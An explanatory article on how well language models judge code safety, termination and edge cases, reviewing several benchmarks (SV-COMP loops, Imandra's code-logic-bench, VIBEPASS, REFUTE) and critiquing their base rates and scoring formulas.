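# How well language models judge edge cases and safety in code, and how often they wrongly call it safe

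## What it means to call code safe

Programmers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to check software as well as write it. A programmer pastes in a function and asks which unusual inputs it has to handle, how many different ways it can behave, or whether it is safe. The model often gives a tool-free answer, based on the source text alone, without running the program or calling an analyser. Such an answer can be right or wrong in a precise sense because computer scientists defined the relevant terms long before language models existed.

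A program is safe only with respect to a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens in any run. One example is that the program never accesses memory outside a buffer (a block of memory reserved for some data). Someone has to supply these properties in a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do.

Reading source code carefully is not always enough to tell whether it is correct. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at that security firm asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python. All three wrote a Python function that returns n + 1. The C and Python versions agree for almost every input, but a C integer has a largest value, and the C language does not define the result of adding 1 to it. The program might wrap round, crash or do something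 else. Python integers have no upper limit, so the Python version returns a bigger number. The largest integer is an *edge case*, an input or state at a boundary, or in a rare combination, where behaviour differs from the usual case. The translation is correct if the C programmer knew that n would never get that large, but wrong if other code relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit. The source does not record which was true.

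### A loop that stops for half its inputs

The next example needs only one variable. It comes from the benchmark of the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest between verification tools, and Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, put it to language models. Its core is this:

```
unsigned int x = any_value();
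while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

An unsigned integer usually has 32 bits, so it holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Subtracting past zero wraps around to the top of that range. Starting from 6, the loop passes through 4 and 2, then stops at 0. Starting from 7, it passes through 5, 3 and 1, and then 1 − 2 wraps to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd. The range contains an even number of values (2³²), so wrapping never turns an odd number into an even one, and a loop that starts from an odd number never reaches 0.

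The *state space* of a program is the set of all situations it can be in, over all its inputs. For this loop that means little more than the 4.3 billion possible values of x. They fall into two *regions*, sets of inputs that the program treats the same way, with exact conditions as their borders: x is even, and the loop stops; x is odd, and it runs for ever. (A finer count would give 0 a region of its own, since the loop body never runs for it.)

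The claim "this loop always terminates" covers all 4.3 billion starting values. It is false because it holds for only half of them, and the single input 1 is enough to refute it. Such an input is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or sequence of events that breaks a claimed property. A single input cannot prove the claim true, and neither can a million even starting values that all reach zero. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* defines its verdicts with the same asymmetry. A tool answers TRUE if no path through the program violates the specification, and FALSE if one path does.

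Strictly speaking, termination is a *liveness* property rather than a safety property, because it requires that something good eventually happens. A write outside a buffer happens at a definite step, but the counterexample to termination is an infinite run, which nobody can watch to its end. We can still show that this loop never ends when x is odd, because x returns to its starting value after 2,147,483,648 subtractions. The program has no other state, so it must repeat the same steps forever. A deadline would also turn termination into a safety property, because "the loop stops within three billion steps" fails at an identifiable moment. Tests of language models usually use the same question format for both kinds of property. A wrong "yes, it always terminates" counts as a *false-safe verdict*, a statement that code is safe, or that a property holds, when it does not. The opposite mistake,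 calling code faulty when the property in question holds, is a *false alarm*.

The verdict also changes with the property. Bayer and colleagues ask about five of them:

- **Memory safety:** the program never accesses or releases memory invalidly and never loses track of memory it has allocated.
- **No overflow:** no arithmetic on signed integers leaves the range of its type.
- **No data race:** two threads never access the same memory at the same time, with at least one of them writing, unless the accesses are atomic (indivisible).
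- **Unreachability:** the program never calls a designated error function.
- **Termination:** every run reaches the end of the program.

The loop violates only the last property. The overflow property covers only signed integers, so the loop's wrapping doesn't violate it, even though it looks like an overflow. A reader who answers "unsafe, it overflows" has therefore raised a false alarm, although the program is faulty in another way.

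### What tests, reading and proofs can establish

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. A failing test gives a counterexample that anyone can repeat, but a passing test shows only that the program works on that one input. Random testing works well on the loop because half of all inputs fail. The chance that ten random starts are all even, and so miss the fault, is 1 in 1,024. If only one of the 4.3 billion possible values failed, ten million random tests would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. The tester also has to decide how long to wait for the loop to finish. The even start 4,294,967,294 takes more than two billion subtractions to reach zero, so a tester who gave up after one billion would wrongly report an endless loop.

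A reader can in principle reason about every input, as the proof about odd and even numbers above does. But only another reader checks that reasoning, and a plausible wrong argument looks much like a right one. One large model noticed the wrapping and still concluded that the loop must end. Trail of Bits describes the opposite error, in which Claude blamed correct code for a crash in the company's plagiarism detector, Vendetect. Given the code and the error trace, Claude rewrote a recursive function (one that calls itself). This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests failed. The actual trigger was outside the function. A repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and the Mac file system ignored capitalisation. The repair had looked sensible on reading, and running the tests showed that it was wrong.

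*Formal verification* means proving by machine that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification for all inputs. Verifiers rely heavily on a *solver*, a program that decides whether logical constraints can be satisfied. To check a property, a verifier can use the solver to look for an input that breaks it. The solver either finds one, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the tool, contrasts testing, which evaluates finitely many runs, with verification, which aims for a proof or a counterexample over all inputs, typically infinitely many.

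A proof of safety holds only under its assumptions. SV-COMP lets tools assume that a request for memory always succeeds, so a proof of memory safety under its rules does not cover a machine that has run out of memory. In CodeLogician, a language model translates the source code into a formal model, and the proof applies only to that model. If the translation treated the C integer n from the first example as a mathematical integer, a machine could prove that n + 1 is always greater than n, even though the claim could fail on real hardware when n is the largest integer.

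### Why a verifier may answer "unknown"

Verification tools can answer "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", partly for a theoretical reason. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, as *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could follow each run until it stopped or repeated a state, but in practice there are far too many states. Two 32-bit integers already have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and checking a billion of them a second would take more than 500 years.

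Tools therefore approximate, and some err in only one direction. A method is *sound* if it never calls a faulty program safe, given its stated assumptions. *ReFuncTion* (Moussaoui Remil and Urban, 2026) describes a sound analyser for termination. It searches for a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. When x starts even in the loop above, x divided by 2 is such a quantity, because it counts the subtractions left. The analyser works backwards from the end of the program and collects the starting states for which it has found such a quantity. If these cover every possible start, it reports that the program terminates. Otherwise, it reports "unknown".

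ReFuncTion made no mistakes in the 2026 competition, but it rarely gave an answer. It produced 111 correct results, 131 unknowns and 206 time-outs, and it rejected 1,926 of the 2,384 termination tasks because they used language features it does not support. Unsigned integers are among those features, so it would have rejected the little loop too. An "unknown" result did not mean "unsafe", since 101 of the programs it could not decide do terminate.

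Broader tools also leave many tasks unsolved. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the best verifier in the competition's unreachability category solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each. Verifiers also have bugs of their own, which lead to a few wrong answers. The overall winner for C raised seven false alarms and wrongly gave a verdict of safe three times across 36,402 tasks.

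### Two error rates

The rate at which a model wrongly calls code safe can mean two things. The first is the *miss rate*, the share of faulty programs that the model fails to flag. Most misses are false-safe verdicts, though some studies, including the one by Bayer and colleagues, also count unreadable and timed-out answers as errors. The second is the share of faulty programs among those the model calls safe.

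The two can differ widely, depending on how common faults are (the base rate). Suppose a model misses 20% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. These rates and the four batches of 1,000 programs in the table are invented.

| Faulty programs in the batch | Faulty but called safe | Correct and called safe | Share of safe verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 90 | 67% |
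| 500 | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 200 | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| 20 | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |

The model is equally good at reading code in every row. In general, if p is the share of programs that are faulty, m the miss rate and a the share of correct programs that draw a false alarm, then the share of safe verdicts that are wrong is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − a)).

m and a are enough to compare two models, but someone deciding whether to ship code that a model has called safe needs the result of the formula, which requires an estimate of p. The same effect works in reverse for warnings. In the last batch, the model flags 16 faulty programs and 98 correct ones, so 86% of its warnings are false. The arithmetic also assumes that m stays the same from one batch to the next, but it will change if faults are harder to detect in one batch than in another.

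Benchmarks differ considerably in their base rates. In the SV-COMP 2025 collection, the property holds in about 80% of tasks. A script that always printed "safe" would score 80% accuracy there, and only 20% of its safe verdicts would be wrong, but its miss rate would be 100%. For this reason, Bayer and colleagues built a test set of 500 tasks, with the property holding in half and violated in half, and report accuracy on each half separately. Sultan and colleagues kept the competition's mix for termination, in which 65.6% of programs terminate. The share of safe verdicts that are wrong is therefore not comparable between these studies, and neither study's figure applies to a company's codebase, where the base rate is usually unknown.

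### Judging, refuting and enumerating

Studies of how language models reason about code use three different tasks, and a model's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Judging means giving a verdict on whether a property holds, and Bayer and colleagues ask models only for that verdict. A verdict is easy to score when the true answer is known, but random guessing gets half of the verdicts right on a balanced test, and a correct verdict may rest on a bad argument. Their prompt also allows only two answers, "OKAY" and "ERROR", so a model that cannot tell whether the property holds can't answer "unknown" as a verifier can.

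Refuting a claim that code is safe means producing a counterexample. For the loop, the answer "1" is one, and a checker can confirm it without trusting whoever supplied it. Guessing helps much less when a counterexample is required. Sultan and colleagues require a model that predicts non-termination to supply a witness, which describes an infinite path and is checked by a separate tool. They find that models often give the right verdict with an invalid witness. Failing to find a counterexample, however, does not show that the code is safe.

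Enumerating means listing the regions, with their exact borders, or the edge cases along those borders. It is the most demanding of the three tasks, because a complete and correct list for the loop ("even: stops; odd: never stops") provides both the verdict and counterexamples, while neither of those provides the list. Lin and colleagues test enumeration directly, with questions about the size of a program's state space, its decision boundaries and its edge cases. Sultan and colleagues set a related task, in which the model must write a condition describing every input that makes a program run forever. A solver checks whether the model's condition is logically equivalent to the correct one, and a partial answer is marked wrong. For the loop, only "x is odd" would pass. The answer "x = 1" would name a real failure but leave out two billion others, and "x > 0" would catch every failing input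 but wrongly include the positive even numbers.

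## Counting a program's behaviours and listing its edge cases

Lin and colleagues created 50 Python programs and wrote three questions about each to measure how well language models list what a program can do. They published the collection in January 2026 as code-logic-bench. The programs imitate real systems, including the handshake that opens a secure internet connection, robots sharing a warehouse, a stock options dealer, and the safety controls of a nuclear reactor. All 50 are *state machines*, programs that keep a record of the current situation and update it one step at a time according to rules.

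Some of the questions ask how many distinct scenarios a part of the program has. Others ask under what conditions it behaves in a certain way, or whether it can ever break a rule. The yes-or-no conclusions get a separate score, "direction accuracy". Lin and colleagues put the questions to Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok Code Fast 1. According to the project's GitHub page, Imandra's *code-logic-bench*, the models answered from the source code alone, without tools.

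### How region decomposition produces the reference answers

Lin and colleagues take their reference answers from *region decomposition*, which splits a function's inputs into regions. For each region, their engine ImandraX gives the exact conditions for entering it, a sample input, and the function's result, which can be a fixed value or a formula.

Ignatovich (2019), in *Describing Algorithms*, an introduction by one of Imandra's founders, illustrates the technique with two short functions. In Python they look like this:

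```
def g(x):
    if x > 22: return 9
    return 100 + x

def f(x):
    if x > 99: return 100
    if 23 < x < 70: return 89 + x
    if x > 20: return g(x) + 20
    if x > -2: return 103
    return 99
```

How many different things can f do with a whole number? The engine runs f on a symbol that stands for every integer at once. At each `if` it splits the inputs into those that meet the condition and those that don't, and follows both groups. When f calls g, the engine carries the conditions collected so far into g and goes on splitting there. A solver can then discard any combination of conditions that no number satisfies. Ignatovich reports seven regions for f, and tracing the branches by hand gives the same number:

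| Input x | Result of f(x) |
|---|---|
| −2 or less | 99 |
| −1 to 20 | 103 |
| 21 and 22 | x + 120 |
| 23 | 29 |
| 24 to 69 | x + 89 |
| 70 to 99 | 29 |
| 100 or more | 100 |

The number 23 forms its own region. It is just below the range that starts at 24, so it goes to the next branch, where it is just above the largest number that g treats as small. As a result, f returns 142 for 22, 29 for 23 and 113 for 24, although no line of the code handles 23 separately. Lin and colleagues call such gaps "dead zones". Their programs often contain these gaps, and often contain overrides, where a special condition takes precedence over the normal rules except in certain subcases.

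According to Imandra's manual for ImandraX, with the default settings the regions in such a list typically do not overlap, and together they cover every input. A chain of `if` statements built from the list would therefore behave exactly like the original function, so a decomposition can serve as an answer key for questions that ask for all the cases.

The benchmark programs need two further steps. Before the decomposition, a language model translates the Python into a formal model, as always in CodeLogician. Afterwards, a language model turns the engine's output into a written answer, which Lin and colleagues treat as correct. If the translation changed the program's behaviour, or the written answer misreported the regions, a model that had read the Python correctly would lose marks. The repository holds the translation and the engine's raw output for each program, so anyone can check for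 such mistakes.

### Best at following branches, worst at counting

Four grader models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4 Fast) compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1 on each measure that applied to the question. Lin and colleagues averaged the four scores. Apart from direction accuracy, the results were as follows:

| Measure | What earns a high score | Mean of five models | Best model |
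|---|---|---|---|
| State-space estimation | Giving a number of scenarios close to the number of regions | 0.186 | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.222) |
| Coverage | Identifying a large share of the scenarios | 0.490 | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.524) |
| Edge cases | Naming a large share of the edge cases in the decomposition | 0.597 | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.640) |
| Outcome precision | Stating conditions exactly instead of vaguely | 0.613 | GPT-5.2 (0.659) |
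| Decision boundaries | Naming a large share of the conditions that separate regions | 0.695 | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.763) |
| Control flow | Getting the order of conditions, the branching, the early exits and the overrides right | 0.746 | GPT-5.2 (0.810) |

The models were good at following the structure a programmer had written but much worse at working out how many cases it produces. For example, when asked for the distinct responses of an environmental monitoring program, a model listed the main alert levels. The decomposition had orders of magnitude more regions, because sensor drift, timing, measurement ranges and each pollutant's limits combine in many ways.

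The edge-case score depends on what counts as an edge case. Lin and colleagues count any region with at least one of these features:

- three or more conditions that must all hold together;
- an exact equality at a threshold, such as x = 10;
- a departure from the common case, such as a sensor failure or a timeout;
- an outcome that contradicts naive expectations;
- a safety-critical failure, such as an error state or a broken invariant (a condition that should always hold).

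The definition is deliberately broad. It would cover the number 23 in the small function above, because that condition is a surprising exact equality. But combinations of three conditions are common in programs with several inputs, so nearly every region of some programs could qualify. Whether an outcome is surprising is a matter of judgement, which was left to the grader models. A score of 0.597 therefore means that the tested models named about 60% of what the graders considered edge cases. The tested models typically found the main operating modes of a monitoring system, but missed cases where a subsystem in an unusual state could still trigger a critical action indirectly, for example through a vote among several subsystems.

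Some of the scoring rules are generous. The formulas for edge cases and decision boundaries divide the number of correct items by the number in the reference and deduct nothing for items that a model made up, so a long, careless list can score as well as a precise one. For coverage, graders had to use whichever of several methods gave the highest score. Acknowledging that there were many scenarios, without listing any, still earned 0.25. The mean of 0.490 is therefore not quite the share of scenarios that models found, although Lin and colleagues read it that way.

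The rule for outcome precision is too strict in one respect. It gives 0.8 to an answer with the right value and an "approximately equivalent" operator. Its example is "greater than 19" where the reference has "at least 20", but these are the same condition for whole numbers. The rule gives 0.5 to "at least 18", which is wrong for two inputs, and 0.2 to a vague answer in the correct direction, such as "high" when the threshold is 620.

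### 117 regions for a ship

Lin and colleagues examine a program that decides whether to approve a transport route and whether to switch on emergency routing, based on the mode of transport, the cargo, the weather and the political situation. They asked the models how many distinct routing scenarios exist for sea transport under political tension, which in this program can mean tensions, sanctions or a war zone. The decomposition has 117 regions. GPT-5.2 answered 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14, Grok Code Fast 1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered 15, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60.

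Most of these numbers are easy to reconstruct. GPT-5.2 counted only the three levels of political risk. Multiplying those by the five kinds of weather, from clear skies to a hurricane, gives 3 × 5 = 15. Gemini 3 Pro also included the four types of cargo, which gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. All the models counted categories, which are inputs for which the code lists a few named values.

The remaining regions come from numbers. The program switches on emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold:

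- the cargo is worth more than 100,000;
- a value called `time_critical` is below 24;
- the route costs less than 1,000;
- the route takes less than 72 hours.

Gemini 3 Pro's method counts hazardous cargo travelling by sea in clear weather under sanctions as one scenario, but this scenario contains at least two behaviours. In one of the decomposition's regions for this scenario, the cargo is worth at least 100,001 and `time_critical` is at most 23. Three of the four conditions hold there, so emergency routing is on. If the cargo is worth 100,000 instead, only two conditions hold and emergency routing stays off.

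The cargo's value and `time_critical` can each fall on either side of a threshold, so together they can split a combination of categories into up to four regions. If they did this for all 60 combinations, there would be 240 regions. There are only 117, about two per combination, because the thresholds do not always matter. For example, on a route that is both slow and expensive, at most two conditions can hold, and emergency routing stays off whatever the cargo is worth.

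Such undercounting would matter to someone planning tests. A tester who accepted the answer 15 and wrote one test for each pairing of risk level and weather could easily use the same cargo value in all of them, and so test only one side of the 100,000 threshold. The models did much better when the code explicitly named the relevant combinations. All five found both situations in which the same program refuses to send standard cargo by air, which are when a hurricane coincides with either sanctions or a war zone.

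### A formula that barely separates good estimates from bad ones

Lin and colleagues turn each estimate into a score with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + log₂(d + 1)),

where d is the difference between the estimate and the number of regions, whichever is larger. An exact answer scores 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.5, and an answer that is off by three scores 0.33. Answers that give no number at all score 0. Applied to the sea-transport question, the formula gives these scores:

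| Model | Estimate | Regions divided by estimate | Difference d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 2.0 | 57 | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 7.8 | 102 | 0.130 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 15 | 7.8 | 102 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 8.4 | 103 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 39 | 114 | 0.127 |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimate was off by a factor of 2 and GPT-5.2's by a factor of 39, yet their scores differ by less than 0.02. This happens because the formula takes the logarithm of the difference between the estimate and the true number. When the true number is 117, estimates from 0 to 60 differ from it by 57 to 117, and taking the logarithm makes their scores nearly the same. An estimate of 231 would score exactly the same as GPT-5.2's estimate of 3, because both are 114 away from 117, even though 231 is only about twice the true number.

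Lin and colleagues say they use a logarithm because an error of orders of magnitude is worse than a small absolute error. Their example is an estimate of 10 scenarios when there are 1,000. Their formula gives that estimate a score of 0.091. An estimate of 500, which has the right order of magnitude, scores 0.100.

The same relative error also gets very different scores in small and large programs. A model that finds two regions where there are four scores 0.39, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.15 for finding about half of 117. A low average can therefore come from programs with many regions as well as from bad estimates, which makes the overall mean of 0.186 hard to interpret. A single answer with that score would be off by about 20, which is a large error if the program has 21 regions and a small one if it has 1,000. The mean also includes zeros for answers that gave no number, so it combines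 bad counts with missing ones.

The raw estimates are more informative than the scores because they show that all five models' estimates were too low on this question, and by how much.

### What counts as one behaviour

Another difficulty is that the number 117 depends on how ImandraX divides up the inputs. Lin and colleagues give a simpler example, a shop's discount rule. Premium customers get a discount of 20 if they order more than 100 and 10 otherwise. Standard customers get 10 if they order more than 100 and 0 otherwise. ImandraX finds four regions, one for each combination of customer type and order size. Two of them have the same discount, 10, so counting outcomes would give three. Imandra's manual describes an operation that merges regions with the same result, which would also give three here.

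Ignatovich describes a case where the engine does this kind of merging automatically. His function returns true if its input a is above 10, true if a is above 5, and false otherwise. It has three branches but only two possible results. The engine reported one region, with the result "a > 5", because that single expression describes the function for every input. He adds that the approach would not scale without this merging.

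The number of regions also depends on the engine's settings. In Imandra's *Region Decomposition*, a guide to an earlier version of the engine, one small function has three regions by default but two after *pruning*, which discards regions that no input can reach. (The discarded region required the square of a number to be negative.) Pruning can miss impossible regions. Another function in the guide checks whether reversing a list twice gives back the original list. It always does, but the engine could not prove this, so it kept the impossible case and marked it as unknown. The user can also set the engine to treat certain functions as black boxes, which reduces the count, or to consider only some inputs, which can split one region in two. Lin and colleagues say that each region in a decomposition comes with a sample input, which should keep impossible regions out of their counts, but the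 counts still depend on the other settings.

The models could not have known these conventions from the question, which asked for "distinct routing scenarios" without defining a scenario. The term could mean a combination of circumstances, a path through the code, or an outcome. If the program returned only its two decisions, on approval and on emergency routing, there could be at most four outcomes. Counting outcomes, GPT-5.2's answer of 3 would have been close, but for the wrong reason, because it had counted levels of political risk. The estimation score therefore partly measures how well a model guessed the engine's way of counting.

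The models' counts still appear incomplete under any reading that distinguishes circumstances. Whether the cargo value is above or below 100,000 can change the decision, just as rain or snow can, but none of the five models appears to have included it. The finding that models overlook numeric thresholds when they count is therefore better supported than the claim that they were wrong by a factor of 2 to 39.

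### Who wrote the benchmark and who marked it

Imandra, the company behind the paper, sells access to CodeLogician, the tool that produced the reference answers, for $25 to $799 a month. On its home page, *AI reasoning where correctness matters most*, Imandra presents the benchmark as evidence of "a fundamental limitation of LLM-only approaches". CodeLogician scores 100% by design, because its own answers are the answer key.

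The choice of programs also favours the tool. On its product site, *Logical reasoning for AI coding agents*, Imandra recommends language models alone for simple scripts, data transformations and routine database services, and CodeLogician for state machines, financial rules and access control. All 50 benchmark programs are state machines. These are a reasonable place to look for missed edge cases, but the average scores are weak evidence of how well models enumerate the behaviours of ordinary code, which may have fewer interacting thresholds.

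Imandra chose the programs, the questions, the reference answers and the scoring rules, all of which affect how large the gap looks. That does not make the results false, and the company has published the programs, the answers and the scores.

The grader models add another uncertainty. For state-space estimation, they only had to extract a number from the answer before the formula was applied, using the midpoint of a range and working out unfinished products such as "4 × 5 × 3". Scoring edge cases is much harder. A grader has to identify which regions in the decomposition are edge cases and then match them against a loosely worded answer, and a program like the transport one has more than a hundred regions. This is close to the task at which the larger models did poorly. Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four graders to reduce the bias of any one of them, but they do not report a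 comparison with human markers, and averaging would not remove a mistake that all four share. They acknowledge that this kind of grading varies and plan to add checks that need no language model, such as tests generated from the regions.

### Whether the limits are architectural

All five models scored between 0.164 and 0.222 on state-space estimation. Lin and colleagues infer from this that "fundamental architectural limitations" affect current language models in broadly the same way when they work without formal tools.

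The similar scores are poor evidence for that, because the formula can give very different estimates similar scores. In the transport example, the highest estimate was 20 times the lowest, but the scores were nearly identical. Single answers with scores of 0.164 and 0.222 would be off by about 33 and 10 respectively, a threefold difference.

The experiment was also not designed to identify a cause. All five systems are large language models, and each answered the same questions from source code alone. If the architecture were the cause, the failure should persist when other things change, such as the prompt. Lin and colleagues report no test with a prompt that explains what counts as a region and asks the model to include numeric thresholds. In the transport example, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seem to have used the same method, multiplying categories, and their answers differ by a factor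 of four because only one of them included the cargo. Instructions about what to count might change that.

A better argument for expecting trouble as programs grow is that a program with n independent yes-or-no conditions can have up to 2ⁿ regions, which is about a thousand for 10 conditions and about a million for 20. Neither a person nor a language model could list a million regions in an answer. Counting them is easier, because it may take only careful multiplication or a short script. But the five models answered without running any code, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether they could have written such a script.

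Newer models have done somewhat better in the published results. By May 2026, Imandra had added Claude Opus 4.6 to the ranking on its product site with an overall score of 64.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 61.7% and GPT-5.2 at 61.3%. The ranking gives only averages across all the measures, so readers can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 counts regions better or improved elsewhere. The older models' scores had also risen since the paper, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 60.1% and GPT-5.2 58.9%. The site does not explain these gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points. Given shifts of that size, the new model's lead of 3.2 points over its predecessor is modest.

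Even Claude Opus 4.6 is now well behind the frontier. When it came out on 5 February 2026, it ranked second among the models that the research group Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page now ranks it 42nd of 248. It has 156 points on the group's capability index, and the leading model has 173.

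## Finding an input that breaks a program

Grading a list of edge cases takes judgement, but anyone can check a claimed failing input by running the program on it. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), from a mostly Salesforce team, uses this kind of check in a benchmark of 173 faulty programs that language models wrote for 76 competitive programming problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its problem, and the median program passes 71%, according to Salesforce's announcement. Twelve models had to judge whether a program was correct, write a test that exposed the fault, and repair the code.

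*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of this kind of fault. A program has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a 9 kg limit, and it always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. Given one $8 item that weighs 7 kg and three $3 items that weigh 3 kg each, the program takes the $8 item and has no room for another. The three $3 items would have fit and been worth $9 in total.

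A test in VIBEPASS consists of an input like this one and the expected output, here 9. The test counts as working if the input obeys the problem's rules, a correct reference program returns the expected output, and the faulty program returns something else.

### Judging, breaking and repairing the same programs

The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average of all twelve. For the third column, the models were told that the program was faulty, while for the last two they had to decide whether it was.

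| Model | Solves the problem from scratch | Writes a valid input | Writes a working test | Calls the program faulty | Calls it faulty and writes a working test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 80.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 71.1 | 90.2 | 72.3 | 85.0 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 89.0 | 68.8 | 80.4 | 48.0 |
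| GPT-5 Nano | 48.7 | 92.5 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 89.6 | 26.0 | 39.9 | 15.6 |
| Mean of 12 models | 63.1 | 86.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 49.9 |

Most of the models' failures came from choosing the input. On average, 86.4% of their inputs obeyed the rules, but only 63.8% also made the faulty program go wrong. When a model found such an input, it nearly always gave the right output too, so 61.3% of attempts were complete working tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote valid inputs more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but broke less than a third as many programs. Skill at writing code also didn't reliably predict success, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but wrote slightly fewer working tests.

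The judging scores are all whole multiples of 1/173, so the models seem to have judged only the 173 faulty programs. If so, the average miss rate was 28.6%, ranging from 15.0% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 60.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A model that called every program faulty would then have scored 100%, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

The average model gave a working test for only about two thirds of the programs it correctly judged faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 80.4% of the programs as faulty but gave a working test for only 48.0%.

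Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the models could expose the faults in the same programs once told that a fault existed. The models wrote working tests for 71.2% of the programs they had recognised as faulty and for 33.6% of those they had wrongly called correct. Some of the successes in the second group may be luck, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Still, they are a reason to ask for a breaking input even after a model has called a program safe, provided that someone can run the result.

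On average, having a failing test did not make repair easier. The 11 models in this part of the study fixed 47.6% of programs with no test, 45.9% with a test from the earlier task, and 41.6% when they first had to write their own. Many of these tests were wrong, and a wrong test can lead a model to try to fix a fault that isn't there. But even a model with a genuine counterexample may be unable to find the cause. Where both the supplied test and the model's own test worked, the models fixed 63.9% of programs with no test, 57.8% with the supplied test, and 64.2% with their own.

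All these scores depend on the reference programs. Bansal and colleagues call them "silver" because they pass every official test but may still contain faults. If a correct test triggered one of those faults, the benchmark would mark the test as wrong.

### An earlier result of under 9%

In February 2025 the task looked much harder. Sinha and colleagues built the REFUTE benchmark from 324 incorrect submissions to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model has to write a short program that prints a counterexample, which is an input that obeys the problem's rules but for which the submission and the official solution give different outputs.

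The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found inputs that broke fewer than 9% of the submissions, even when it could run code and see the results. When also given the correct solution, it reached only 9.3%. The result is dated, because all five models are from early 2025 or before, but *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) still cites it as the reference figure for algorithmic problems.

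Sinha and colleagues contrast it with the share of the problems that o3-mini could solve from scratch, about 48%. They did not measure that share. They estimated it from contest ratings, with the formula

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400)),

where p is the rating of the problem and r the rating of the model. A model has an even chance on a problem with its own rating, and a chance of about 9% on one rated 400 points higher. Averaging over the problems gives 48.7% for o3-mini.

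The comparison suggests that finding a fault is much harder than writing a correct program, but part of the gap comes from how the submissions were chosen. Sinha and colleagues favored submissions that had passed every official test before a human expert broke them, and removed 58 that random inputs could break within a minute. The remaining faults were unusually well hidden. In VIBEPASS, by contrast, the median program fails 29% of the official tests, and models did about as well on both tasks on average, solving 63.1% of the problems and writing working tests for 61.3% of the faulty programs.

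Models have since scored much higher on a similar task. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), models tried to break incorrect contest submissions that a public dataset's tests had accepted. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them, GPT-5 Mini 51.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 35.7%. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell to 23.8% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

These figures aren't directly comparable with REFUTE's, because the submissions are different and crashes and timeouts count as failures along with wrong answers. The models also worked inside an agent, a program that let them run the code, test hypotheses and correct invalid inputs over several rounds. This helped but does not seem to explain most of the success, since GPT-5 Mini still broke 46.6% of the submissions without the rounds of correction.

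### Predicting what a known input does

To find a breaking input just by reading the code, a model has to work out what the program would do with that input. Two studies test this step separately by giving the model the input and asking for the result.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) used 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each. Five inputs per program were regular, five were edge inputs at or near the limits of what the problem allows (an empty string, a zero, a list of maximum length), and two were invalid, which the model was supposed to point out. The table shows the share of wrong predictions, calculated from the published counts. The paper calls the OpenAI model o4-mini when describing the experiment but GPT-4o in the results.

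| Model | Regular inputs | Edge inputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 2.3% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Across all four models, errors were nearly twice as common on edge inputs as on regular ones. The edge inputs posed two kinds of difficulty. Some were extreme only in size. For example, Gemini counted 96 items in a list of 50 copies of "a" and 50 of "b". Calculation errors like this one made up just over half of the errors on edge inputs, compared with 38% on regular inputs. Other edge inputs depended on a rule that rarely matters. For a loop that counts down from −11 and stops at 0, Claude listed eleven steps, but the loop never runs because −11 is already past 0 in that direction.

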